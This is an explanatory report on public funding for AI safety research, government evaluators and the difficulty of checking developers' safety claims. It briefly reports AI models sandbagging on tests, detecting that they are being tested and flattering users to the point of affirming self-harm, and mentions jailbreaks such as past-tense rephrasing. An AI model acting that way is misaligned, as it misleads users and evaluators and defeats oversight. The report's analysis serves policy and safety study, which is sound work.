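# Public funding for AI safety research and the shortage of technical experts in government

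## Why do proposals to regulate AI ask for research money and government experts?

AI regulation means the laws and official rules on how companies may build, test and release artificial intelligence systems. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Besides rules, proposals to regulate them often include public funding for AI safety research, which is work on preventing harm from AI systems, and specialists inside government who can judge what the companies say about their own products.

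Proposals to regulate AI ask for research money and government experts because the rules they propose require both. If a law requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, researchers need to know how to show that, and the government needs experts who can tell whether a developer has done so.

### What AI safety research covers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes AI safety research as technical work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. Its agenda, which drew on more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and government institutes, covers measuring risks, building safer systems, monitoring them after release, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Four branches of this research come up repeatedly in policy proposals.

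Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A developer may train a model to predict the next word of a text when the real aim is a product that gives accurate and helpful answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these two aims overlap only in part. One result is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user. In April 2025 OpenAI reportedly failed to notice in testing that its GPT-4o model had become sycophantic enough to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Alignment researchers look for training methods that do not produce such models.

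Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves, especially where it could cause serious harm. In one such test, models must identify what went wrong in a virology laboratory procedure. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the human experts on this test.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A frontier model contains billions or trillions of numbers that training has adjusted, and researchers often cannot trace how a given question leads to a given answer. For example, they might want to know which of those numbers make a model refuse to answer a question about a toxin in English but answer it in a language rare in its training data. Current techniques depend on large simplifying assumptions, and Bengio and colleagues warn in the International AI Safety Report that these techniques can mislead people who use them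 badly.

Work on safeguards against misuse includes filters that block dangerous requests from users or dangerous answers from the model. Much of this research tests the safeguards by attacking them. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and one large competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products.

Capabilities research, by contrast, aims to make models that can do more, such as solving harder problems or working for longer without help. The line between the two is blurry, because a model that makes fewer factual mistakes is both safer and easier to sell. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks (standardised tests) with the same models' general ability. Many of the safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training, so a company could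 present a stronger model as a safer one without having done any safety work. The paper proposes counting as safety research only those goals on which researchers can measure progress separately from general improvement. The models it studied are old by now, but the criterion is still useful for anyone awarding public grants, since money for a quality that improves anyway as models grow probably buys very little.

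### What a safety rule takes for granted

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI with cars. The American road-safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, measures what happens to the dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. Crash-safety rules work because the crash test exists and the agency employs people who can run it and read the results.

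Frontier AI has no safety test as reliable as the crash tests used for cars. In older safety-critical industries, a product often has to meet a numerical threshold for reliability. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, says that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The Singapore Consensus, also by Bengio and colleagues, goes further and says that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Many of the contributors work in the field that more research money would support, so a reader may want to discount this a little. But several developers concede much the same about their own models, though they have reason to want the opposite to be true. If a legislature demanded proof of safety today, the regulator would have to block every frontier model or accept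 something weaker than proof. Supporters of such laws hope that research will produce better methods.

Better methods would not solve the second problem, which is that outsiders see only part of what a developer knows about the data it used, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives precedents from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Honest errors are also more likely because AI developers often test their models and write up the results in a hurry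 before a release.

### A regulator reads a safety report

If a developer sent a regulator a report stating that its new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, what would the official who received it have to do?

Developers tend to claim less in real reports. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the developer rates its own model's effect on biological weapons as "Limited". Several larger developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

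The official would first ask what "help" means and who is being helped. Meta's safety framework, which the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies, distinguishes between people of low or moderate skill getting medium-impact chemical or biological weapons and highly skilled people getting high-impact ones. A model could be quite useful to the first group but useless to the second. Different tests in the report cover formal knowledge, tacit knowledge (the know-how that people normally pick up at the laboratory bench), and the ability to design an experiment and repair it when it fails.

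Small choices in testing can also affect the scores a good deal. Beam's developer capped each of the model's answers at 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), ran every automated benchmark three times, and on questions with several correct statements gave credit only when the model picked all the correct ones and no others. These settings are reasonable, but the official still has to know how they affect the result. Under that scoring rule, a model that judges four out of five statements correctly gets no credit for the question, so it can get a low total even if it judges most statements correctly. Three runs are also too few to measure rare successes, since an answer that a model produces once in a hundred attempts will fail to appear in three attempts about 97% of the time.

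Refusals can also make test scores misleading. A model that refuses to answer scores zero, just like one that lacks the answer, but someone who gets around the refusals can extract all of its dangerous knowledge. Beam's developer classified refusals separately from correctness on three of its biology tests. An official should look for this sort of detail, which a layman would probably skip.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Turned into questions for the developer, its main points are these:

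- Which threat does the test concern, and what score would have counted as evidence for or against a dangerous capability?
- Which exact version of the model did you test, and which safeguards were switched on?
- What did you do to draw out the model's best performance?
- How many questions were there, who or what marked the answers, and did you check the marking?
- How did human experts do on the same questions, and how did you recruit them?
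- How long did your staff have to interpret the results before release, and did any of them disagree?

Good answers to all of these questions would show that the developer had reported its tests properly, but not that the tests were any good. McCaslin and colleagues are explicit that their standard covers only the reporting. To judge the tests themselves, the official needs access to the version of the model the developer intends to release, before its release, and preferably also to a version without the training that makes it refuse requests. The official also needs to see details too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the published report. Several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national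 institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

Developers worry about theft. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe an arrangement in which, ideally, the evaluator cannot access the model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. They think such systems are possible, but much of the engineering remains to be done.

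The official's team also needs computing power, meaning specialised chips of its own or guaranteed time on somebody else's. Running a model through a set of questions a few times takes far less computing power than long trials in which it uses tools and works through a task in many steps, but the long trials can reveal things that the short ones miss. Outside testers have reportedly used scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and a way of working, to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. A regulator with only enough computing power to repeat the developer's own test will probably overlook the same problems.

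With all of that in hand, several questions would still be open.

The largest uncertainty is whether a model's high score means it could help someone build a weapon. An attacker would also have to get equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle these remain. Researchers try to measure how much AI helps with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. A later one, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially. Even then, the participants worked on stand-in tasks, because a realistic trial could break national law or the treaties that ban these weapons. Officials may therefore have to judge the risk from a pathogen using evidence about a harmless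 procedure.

Testers also struggle to know whether a model has shown all it can do. In experiments, some models have underperformed during tests, which is called sandbagging. Some can detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models, could draw no reliable conclusion about the alignment of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo was not testing biology, but the same doubt applies to biology tests. In any case, a model's worst behaviour may be worse than anything testers find.

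Finally, most evaluations cover one tool at a time, while an attacker might combine several. Our official could therefore responsibly sign, at most, something like "these tests, under these conditions, did not find dangerous help". Present methods do not support the developer's much stronger claim that the model *cannot* help.

### The kinds of expert a government needs

Hardly anyone could do all of that work alone. It takes at least five kinds of people.

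**Machine-learning researchers** can find out what a model is able to do, notice when it may be performing below its ability, and invent new tests when the old ones stop being informative. **Engineers** build the test software and run it on large clusters of chips. **Security specialists** protect the model and the test results from theft, and attack the safeguards as a criminal would. **Specialist scientists**, here biologists, can judge whether the stand-in task resembles the real one, and whether a step the model got wrong would delay an attacker by an afternoon or a year. Without them, even a government with ten excellent machine-learning researchers could not interpret the report. **Policy staff** know what powers the law gives the regulator, and have to turn "we could not rule it out" into a decision that a minister can defend.

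Three public bodies employ most of the people discussed in the following sections. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the government's science department that tests frontier models and studies how to make them safer. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Kyle (2025) announced the new name in *AI Security Institute*. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act.

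In describing its founding, the British institute says that responsible action on AI requires technical expertise "in the heart of government". It relies on other government bodies for some of that expertise. Kyle, then the science secretary, said that it would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and build on the knowledge of the National Cyber Security Centre. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has a similar brief in America, lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security among the bodies it coordinates with on evaluations. This suggests that governments already have much of the security and weapons expertise they need, and that the new hiring is mostly for people who understand AI models.

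### Authorisation and appropriation

Funding for American proposals is complicated because Congress uses two kinds of law. An authorisation permits a programme to spend up to a certain sum, and a separate appropriation provides the money.

Suppose Congress authorises $60 million a year for five years for an AI testing centre, and newspapers report a $300 million programme. If Congress then appropriates $15 million for the first year, the centre can spend only that much that year, not the $60 million authorised. If Congress appropriates nothing, the centre has permission to spend but no money.

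Money can also arrive before the law that sets up a programme. CAISI was already running in June 2026, when a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. If passed, the bill would make the centre harder to abolish or rename, but its budget would still depend on the appropriation.

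## What have scientists, companies and legislators asked governments to fund?

Since 2023, scientists and campaigners have mostly asked for four things: a minimum share of developers' research budgets to be spent on safety, government grants for researchers outside the companies, much better-funded state institutes, and public computing power that outsiders can use. Employees of the AI companies made a vaguer request in July 2026, for help developing tools to control the pace of AI research, and did not say what it would cost.

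### From a pause to a third of the budget

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, brought the request for public money to a wide audience with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023. People mostly remember its demand that AI laboratories stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, which the laboratories did not do. Among other measures, the letter also asked developers and policymakers for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research", but it gave no sum. Its page shows 31,810 signatures.

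Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute added some detail in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which argued that private companies under-invest in safety. Investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, while by one estimate only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making AI safe (the institute conceded that the true number was probably higher). The institute asked for a significant increase in public funding for alignment, interpretability and robustness, meaning a system's ability to perform reliably in unexpected circumstances. Some experts were then calling for national AI laboratories, which would give academics computers and data they could not otherwise get. The institute proposed reserving at least 25% of such a laboratory's resources for technical safety projects.

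Scientists from China, the West and elsewhere made more ambitious demands in October 2023, when they met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Nineteen people signed a joint statement, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text. The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The most likely reading seems to be a third of a government's own AI research spending, but the wording is ambiguous.

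*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), the best-known version of the demand, called on big technology companies and public research funders to spend a third or more of their AI R&D money on a list of research problems and on safe and ethical use. Besides grants, it suggested that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if somebody makes one that works. Its 25 authors included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They released it a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, as Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023) reported, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

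Six people put their names to both the Oxford statement and the *Science* paper, so these are not two independent endorsements of the same number. Neither group published a calculation showing that a third would be enough. Bengio and colleagues described a third as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities, and estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They argued for the increase on the grounds that bigger models will probably not solve safety problems by themselves, and that few people have worked on many of these problems, so extra work may achieve a lot. They admitted that they did not know whether technical work could solve the problems in time. These arguments make a decent case for spending much more than in 2023, but a finance ministry could not use them to choose between 10%, 33% and 50%.

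The same authors wanted more money for the government's own experts. When the *Science* version came out, the University of Oxford (2024) compared the $10 million annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion, which is 670 times as much. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the FDA regulates thousands of foods, medicines and devices, but it shows how small the institute was at the time.

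### The industry's request for tools

The next large appeal was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. It warned that AI systems might soon do much of the research that produces better AI systems, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports more than 1,200 signatures.

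In one sentence, they ask the US government to "support" an international effort to create the technical means and the rules for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. "Support" could mean a research programme, a few diplomats or a speech. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the regulatory climate might explain this. The government had recently used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks.

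*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes what the money might pay for. Its list includes verification technology, which would let companies or countries that distrust each other check that the other side is keeping an agreement. It also includes more capacity inside government to understand automated AI research, and research on making society more resilient to disruption from AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work at or with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, and they chose measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never came.

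The developers were no more specific about public spending. According to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for such tools. Neither company named a sum or proposed a grant programme in those statements. Gold also reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for an international standards body for new models, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and other industry leaders had endorsed the idea. Such a body would need staff and a budget.

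Some people asked the laboratories to act without waiting for the federal government. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed the July letter, wrote that he wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. A 4 September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged the laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. Several industry leaders backed a slower pace that month, but President Trump dismissed their calls and the Speaker of the House said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

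### Who pays, who chooses and how to check

These requests differ in who pays as well as in size. A grant to a university doesn't affect a developer's own budget. Requiring developers to spend a minimum share of their budgets on safety research might cost the taxpayer almost nothing, but it would let the developers choose the research.

| Request | Who pays | Who chooses the projects | How to check compliance |
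|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of a developer's research budget | The developer | The developer, unless a law sets the topics | Auditors inspect its accounts and computing records, using an agreed definition of safety |
| Public grants | Taxpayers | A funding agency, usually with advice from outside scientists | The agency compares awards with its budget and reads the grantees' results |
| Budget for a state institute | Taxpayers | The institute's leaders, within the task that the government sets | Legislators compare the money provided with the money spent and the work done |
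| Public computing power for outside researchers | Taxpayers, sometimes with donated equipment | A panel that allocates computer time | The operator's logs show who used how much, and a panel judges whether the project was safety research |

A minimum share for safety research is by far the hardest to enforce. An inspector can count chips fairly well, and a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. But Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research is harder to tell from capabilities research. A company could therefore put some of its costs under either heading. Public funders face the same problem when they sort applications, but they can publish their reasons and have less to gain from defining safety research broadly.

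### What would a third amount to?

Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Both totals include the cost of serving customers, so neither is a research budget. Gan reports that at least 73% of one frontier laboratory's computing spending went on things other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. Applying that share to Anthropic's 2025 computing bill would give a rough estimate of its spending on research computing, but this assumes that the two companies are similar, and some of the 73% may have gone on other internal uses.

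| What counts as the research budget | Size | One third |
|---|---|---|
| All operating expenses (certainly too much) | $12.65 billion | $4.22 billion |
| All expenses except computing (still includes sales and administration) | $5.32 billion | $1.77 billion |
| Computing not used for paying customers, at 73% | $5.35 billion | $1.78 billion |
| The previous two rows together | $10.67 billion | $3.56 billion |

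If computing counts, Anthropic's third for 2025 would therefore have been between about $1.8 billion and $3.6 billion. If it doesn't, the third would have been at most $1.8 billion, and probably a good deal less. Today's figure is likely to be much higher. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $4.6 billion for all of 2025.

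The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that Anthropic did not disclose its safety spending in its draft prospectus. The company did publish that safety used 6% of its AI research and development computing power in a sample week in July 2026. If the same share had applied in 2025, safety computing would have cost about $320 million. Raising that share to a third would have cost more than five times as much.

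Anthropic also gave a figure of 12% for the part of this research that AI systems drive. Measured against that smaller total, the company would have to nearly triple its effort. A regulator would have to say in advance which total it meant, and a single week is too short to judge a company by.

The definition of safety matters even more. Bengio and colleagues included robustness, bias and defences against misuse in their list, as well as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer could plausibly count much of its ordinary work on reliable products as robustness research. If it relabelled another 27% of its research computing, its safety share would rise from 6% to 33% without any researcher changing projects. *Safetywashing* proposes a test that leaves out qualities that improve anyway as models grow. This would exclude some of the relabelled work, but probably also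 some useful research, because making a model more reliable often makes it safer.

Even an honest company could reach a third of its computing on safety in different ways. Suppose it uses 6 units of computing for safety and 94 for capabilities. It could move about 27 units from capabilities to safety. It could leave capabilities alone and find 41 more units for safety, perhaps by serving fewer customers. Or it could leave safety at 6 and cut capabilities to 12, which would satisfy the rule without any new safety research. A spending rule meant to produce research can therefore also limit the pace of development, so legislators would need to decide whether they wanted both effects.

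Gan, an economist, has modelled this choice. In his starting scenario, a laboratory puts 50% of its computing into capabilities, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, so safety gets one eleventh of the computing used for research. To raise that to a third, the laboratory could take computing from customers, cutting their share from 45% to 25%, or from capabilities, cutting that share from 50% to about 37%. Gan assumes that the pace of progress varies with the square root of the computing used for capabilities, so the second option would slow progress by about 14%. Nobody has measured that relationship well enough to write it into a law, but the example shows why some 2026 proposals, such as the AI Futures Project's, set minimum shares of computing power instead of shares of a budget.

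The public half of the demand is easier to calculate but depends just as much on definitions. For a government that spends $3 billion a year on AI research, $1 billion of it on computers, a third would be $1 billion including the computers or $667 million without them. The US institute's $10 million in 2024 would have been a third of a research budget of only $30 million.

The share of funding that such a government already spends on safety could vary widely depending on how safety is defined. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute complained that none of the AI research institutes that the US National Science Foundation had set up across many disciplines was working specifically on the large-scale risks of powerful AI. By that standard, none of their funding would count toward the third. Some of their work would presumably count under the broader definition in the *Science* paper, which includes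 ethical use and harms such as bias.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to align "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. It gave the job to a new team called Superalignment, but it did not keep the pledge.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, whose two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though its total use never came close to 20%. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published records that would confirm or refute their account.

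Even with those records, an auditor would have struggled to say how much computing the team was due in any one year. Quartz reported that, according to one source, OpenAI never established whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The promise also covered only computing power "secured to date", which fixed the pool at its 2023 size. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, by the fourth year 5% of the original pool would be about 0.6% of what the company had, and 20% would be 2.5%. To turn such a pledge into law, a legislature would have to state the total, the period and the permitted uses, and name somebody with access to the records.

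### Bills before Congress

American legislators have mostly pursued grants and public computing, which don't require defining a company's research budget. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill on CAISI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered federal AI research funding, cybersecurity, training for teachers and workers, and safety rules for the largest models. They then split it so that different committees could consider the parts. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte said then that the bills could be combined for a vote in December.

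This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, so December is close to the last opportunity. The same deadline applies to the CREATE AI Act, which Obernolte introduced in 2025. It would write into law the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers who cannot afford their own. Such research bills usually authorise money without appropriating it.

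The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, the package's separate safety bill, and might advance it without Obernolte. That need not affect the research bills, but it makes a single bipartisan package look less likely.

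The safety proposals for the new Congress are mainly about rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists compulsory audits, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms and a ban on superintelligence. The firm also mentions Senator Mark Warner's PHD Talent Act, a bill to create faster routes to doctorates in critical technology fields. The bill might eventually produce more people able to do safety research, but the firm's description doesn't mention any places reserved for that field.

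## Who pays for safety research now, and what have public grants bought?

Developers and charities pay for most AI safety research. Governments' dedicated programmes probably supply less than a tenth of the money, although nobody can calculate the share accurately because developers do not publish their safety budgets. Britain's two main grant schemes had funded 80 projects by February 2026, and it is too early to tell what most of them will achieve.

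### Charities, developers and governments

Charitable funding is the easiest to count because several charities publish their grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide for people seeking or giving money, lists eleven funders. Its estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of each total comes from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which gave about $400 million in 2025 and an estimated $1 billion in 2026. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

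The 2026 total is partly guesswork. The running total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The bulletin doubles that increase to estimate $350 million for the year, which assumes that donors will give as much in the second half as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025. The $250 million estimate for its 2026 giving rests on $130 million of announced grants and a plan to give away $1 billion to all causes. Some money is counted twice because one fund gives to another, and a good part of the total goes to training courses, policy work and protection against biological attacks rather than research.

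Safety staff at AI developers are much harder to count. When the columnist Parmy Olson asked four developers how many people worked on safety, they declined to tell her, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm whose software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported that the firm identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Glass.ai may have overcounted by including people on temporary fellowships and participants in bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws), and undercounted by missing anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low and again declined to give their own.

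If each of those 373 people cost $1 million a year, including benefits and office space, the four companies would spend about $370 million a year on safety staff. The $1 million is an assumption and may well be too low for senior researchers.

Estimates of safety spending depend more on whether computing is counted than on the exact salary assumed. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The earlier estimate for 2025 assumed that 73% of computing went to uses other than serving customers, and that 6% of that went to safety. On the same assumptions, safety computing would have cost about $390 million in those six months. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, who would have cost about $60 million over the same period at the assumed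 rate. Counting computing therefore makes Anthropic's safety spending look more than seven times as large.

Developers also give money to outsiders, but the sums are small by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the largest developers set up, helps run an AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported that the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in one round.

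*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built on a database of 323 events up to June 2026, lists about $309 million in government funding. This includes $159 million for AISI, $74 million for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), $36.5 million for Canada, $20 million for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $19.7 million for Australia. Many of these are commitments for several years. Spread over three years, the total would be roughly $100 million a year. About half of the total is AISI's, and most of that seems to be the institute's own funding rather than grants to others.

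The same history's claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is hard to believe. Its itemised grants from every kind of funder total about $335 million for 2024 to mid-2026, less than the $400 million that Coefficient alone gave in 2025 according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. That sum excludes donors' overall totals to avoid double counting, so it probably misses a great deal of charitable money. The history's figures for particular government programmes are still useful.

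| Payer | Period | Rough estimate | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven charitable funders | 2025 | $550 million | Leaves out Coefficient's unpublished grants, counts some money twice and includes work other than research |
| Eleven charitable funders | 2026 | $1.8 billion | Has the same faults, and guesses at the second half of the year |
| Four developers, staff only | One year | $370 million | Assumes $1 million a person and leaves out computing |
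| Anthropic, safety computing only | First half of 2026 | $390 million | Uses another company's ratio and a single week's safety share |
| Five government funders | One year | $100 million | Assumes spending over three years and includes AISI's own costs |

Adding these rows together would give a misleading total, because they cover different periods and different kinds of work. They also leave out the computing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind use for safety work, and money from investors who expect a return. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

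### Safety's share of published papers

Because budgets are secret, many people count papers instead. Recent counts put safety's share of AI research anywhere from about 2% to about 12%, mostly because the people counting defined safety research differently and compared it with different sets of papers.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at mainstream AI conferences and three ethics conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Work on AI ethics, counted separately, made up another 6.0% in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026) found more than 2,000 safety papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences in 2025, or about 12% of the total.

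The two papers each drew on roughly 18,000 to 20,000 papers, so most of the gap probably comes from how they define safety. The largest safety topic in *Brainrot* is "information hazards", which includes models revealing private or dangerous information. Under a stricter definition, some of that might count as privacy or ethics instead. The definition also affects how fast safety research appears to grow. By the broader count, its share rose from 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025, whereas by the narrower one it grew about thirteenfold from 2020 to 2025.

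The lowest figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, even though it defined safety very broadly. The share is low because the total includes AI articles of every kind, including the many on uses in medicine and other fields, and not just papers at the most selective conferences.

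ETO has since extended its data to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* reports that American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 in all. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up about 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be roughly 3%. Some of the increase may only reflect changes in how ETO identifies authors and fields.

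AI safety research has no official definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* points out that the field has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the main research repositories, so ETO had to write its own definition.

Counting what the companies publish is even less reliable. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had an AI model classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind based on their titles. He found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers objected that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which he hadn't searched, and that frontier developers rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable. A company could therefore raise safety's share of its publications by keeping more of its other research secret.

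The number of papers is a poor measure of funding. One economist can write a paper about incentives, while an experiment on a frontier model may need weeks of computing. The number of papers can also grow without dedicated grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, yet yearly papers on the field's main techniques rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The $1 million is probably an undercount, but companies and universities must have paid for most of those papers out of their ordinary budgets.

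### Public money for AI with other aims

Governments are willing to spend much more on AI when safety is not the purpose. On 22 July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. Agencies had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The money is for research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities.

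Britain's Alignment Project had just over £27 million (about $36 million) in February 2026. It is the largest public grant scheme specifically for alignment that has published its awards in detail. The Genesis Mission is nearly 140 times as large, and about 16 times as large as the $309 million of government safety money listed above. These ratios exaggerate the difference a little, because laboratories and datasets cost more than a mathematician's time, and some Genesis projects may make AI more reliable. But if the American government applied the scientists' one-third demand to the Genesis Mission alone, it would have to spend about $1.7 billion on safety research.

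The $5 billion isn't all extra money for science. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that it would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Lawmakers also asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up. The NSF ran America's main public programme for AI safety grants, so another round would have to compete with the Genesis Mission for a shrinking budget.

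Kovac reports that proposed regulations would also let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, decide which proposals get federal money. Thousands of scientists objected. Kratsios defended the change, saying that too few grants aimed at groundbreaking ideas, and promised that NSF awards would still depend on merit.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The official call, *The Alignment Project*, set out two main questions: how developers can stop an AI system from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when it is trying to, and how they can design systems that don't try in the first place. AISI welcomed people who had never worked on either question.

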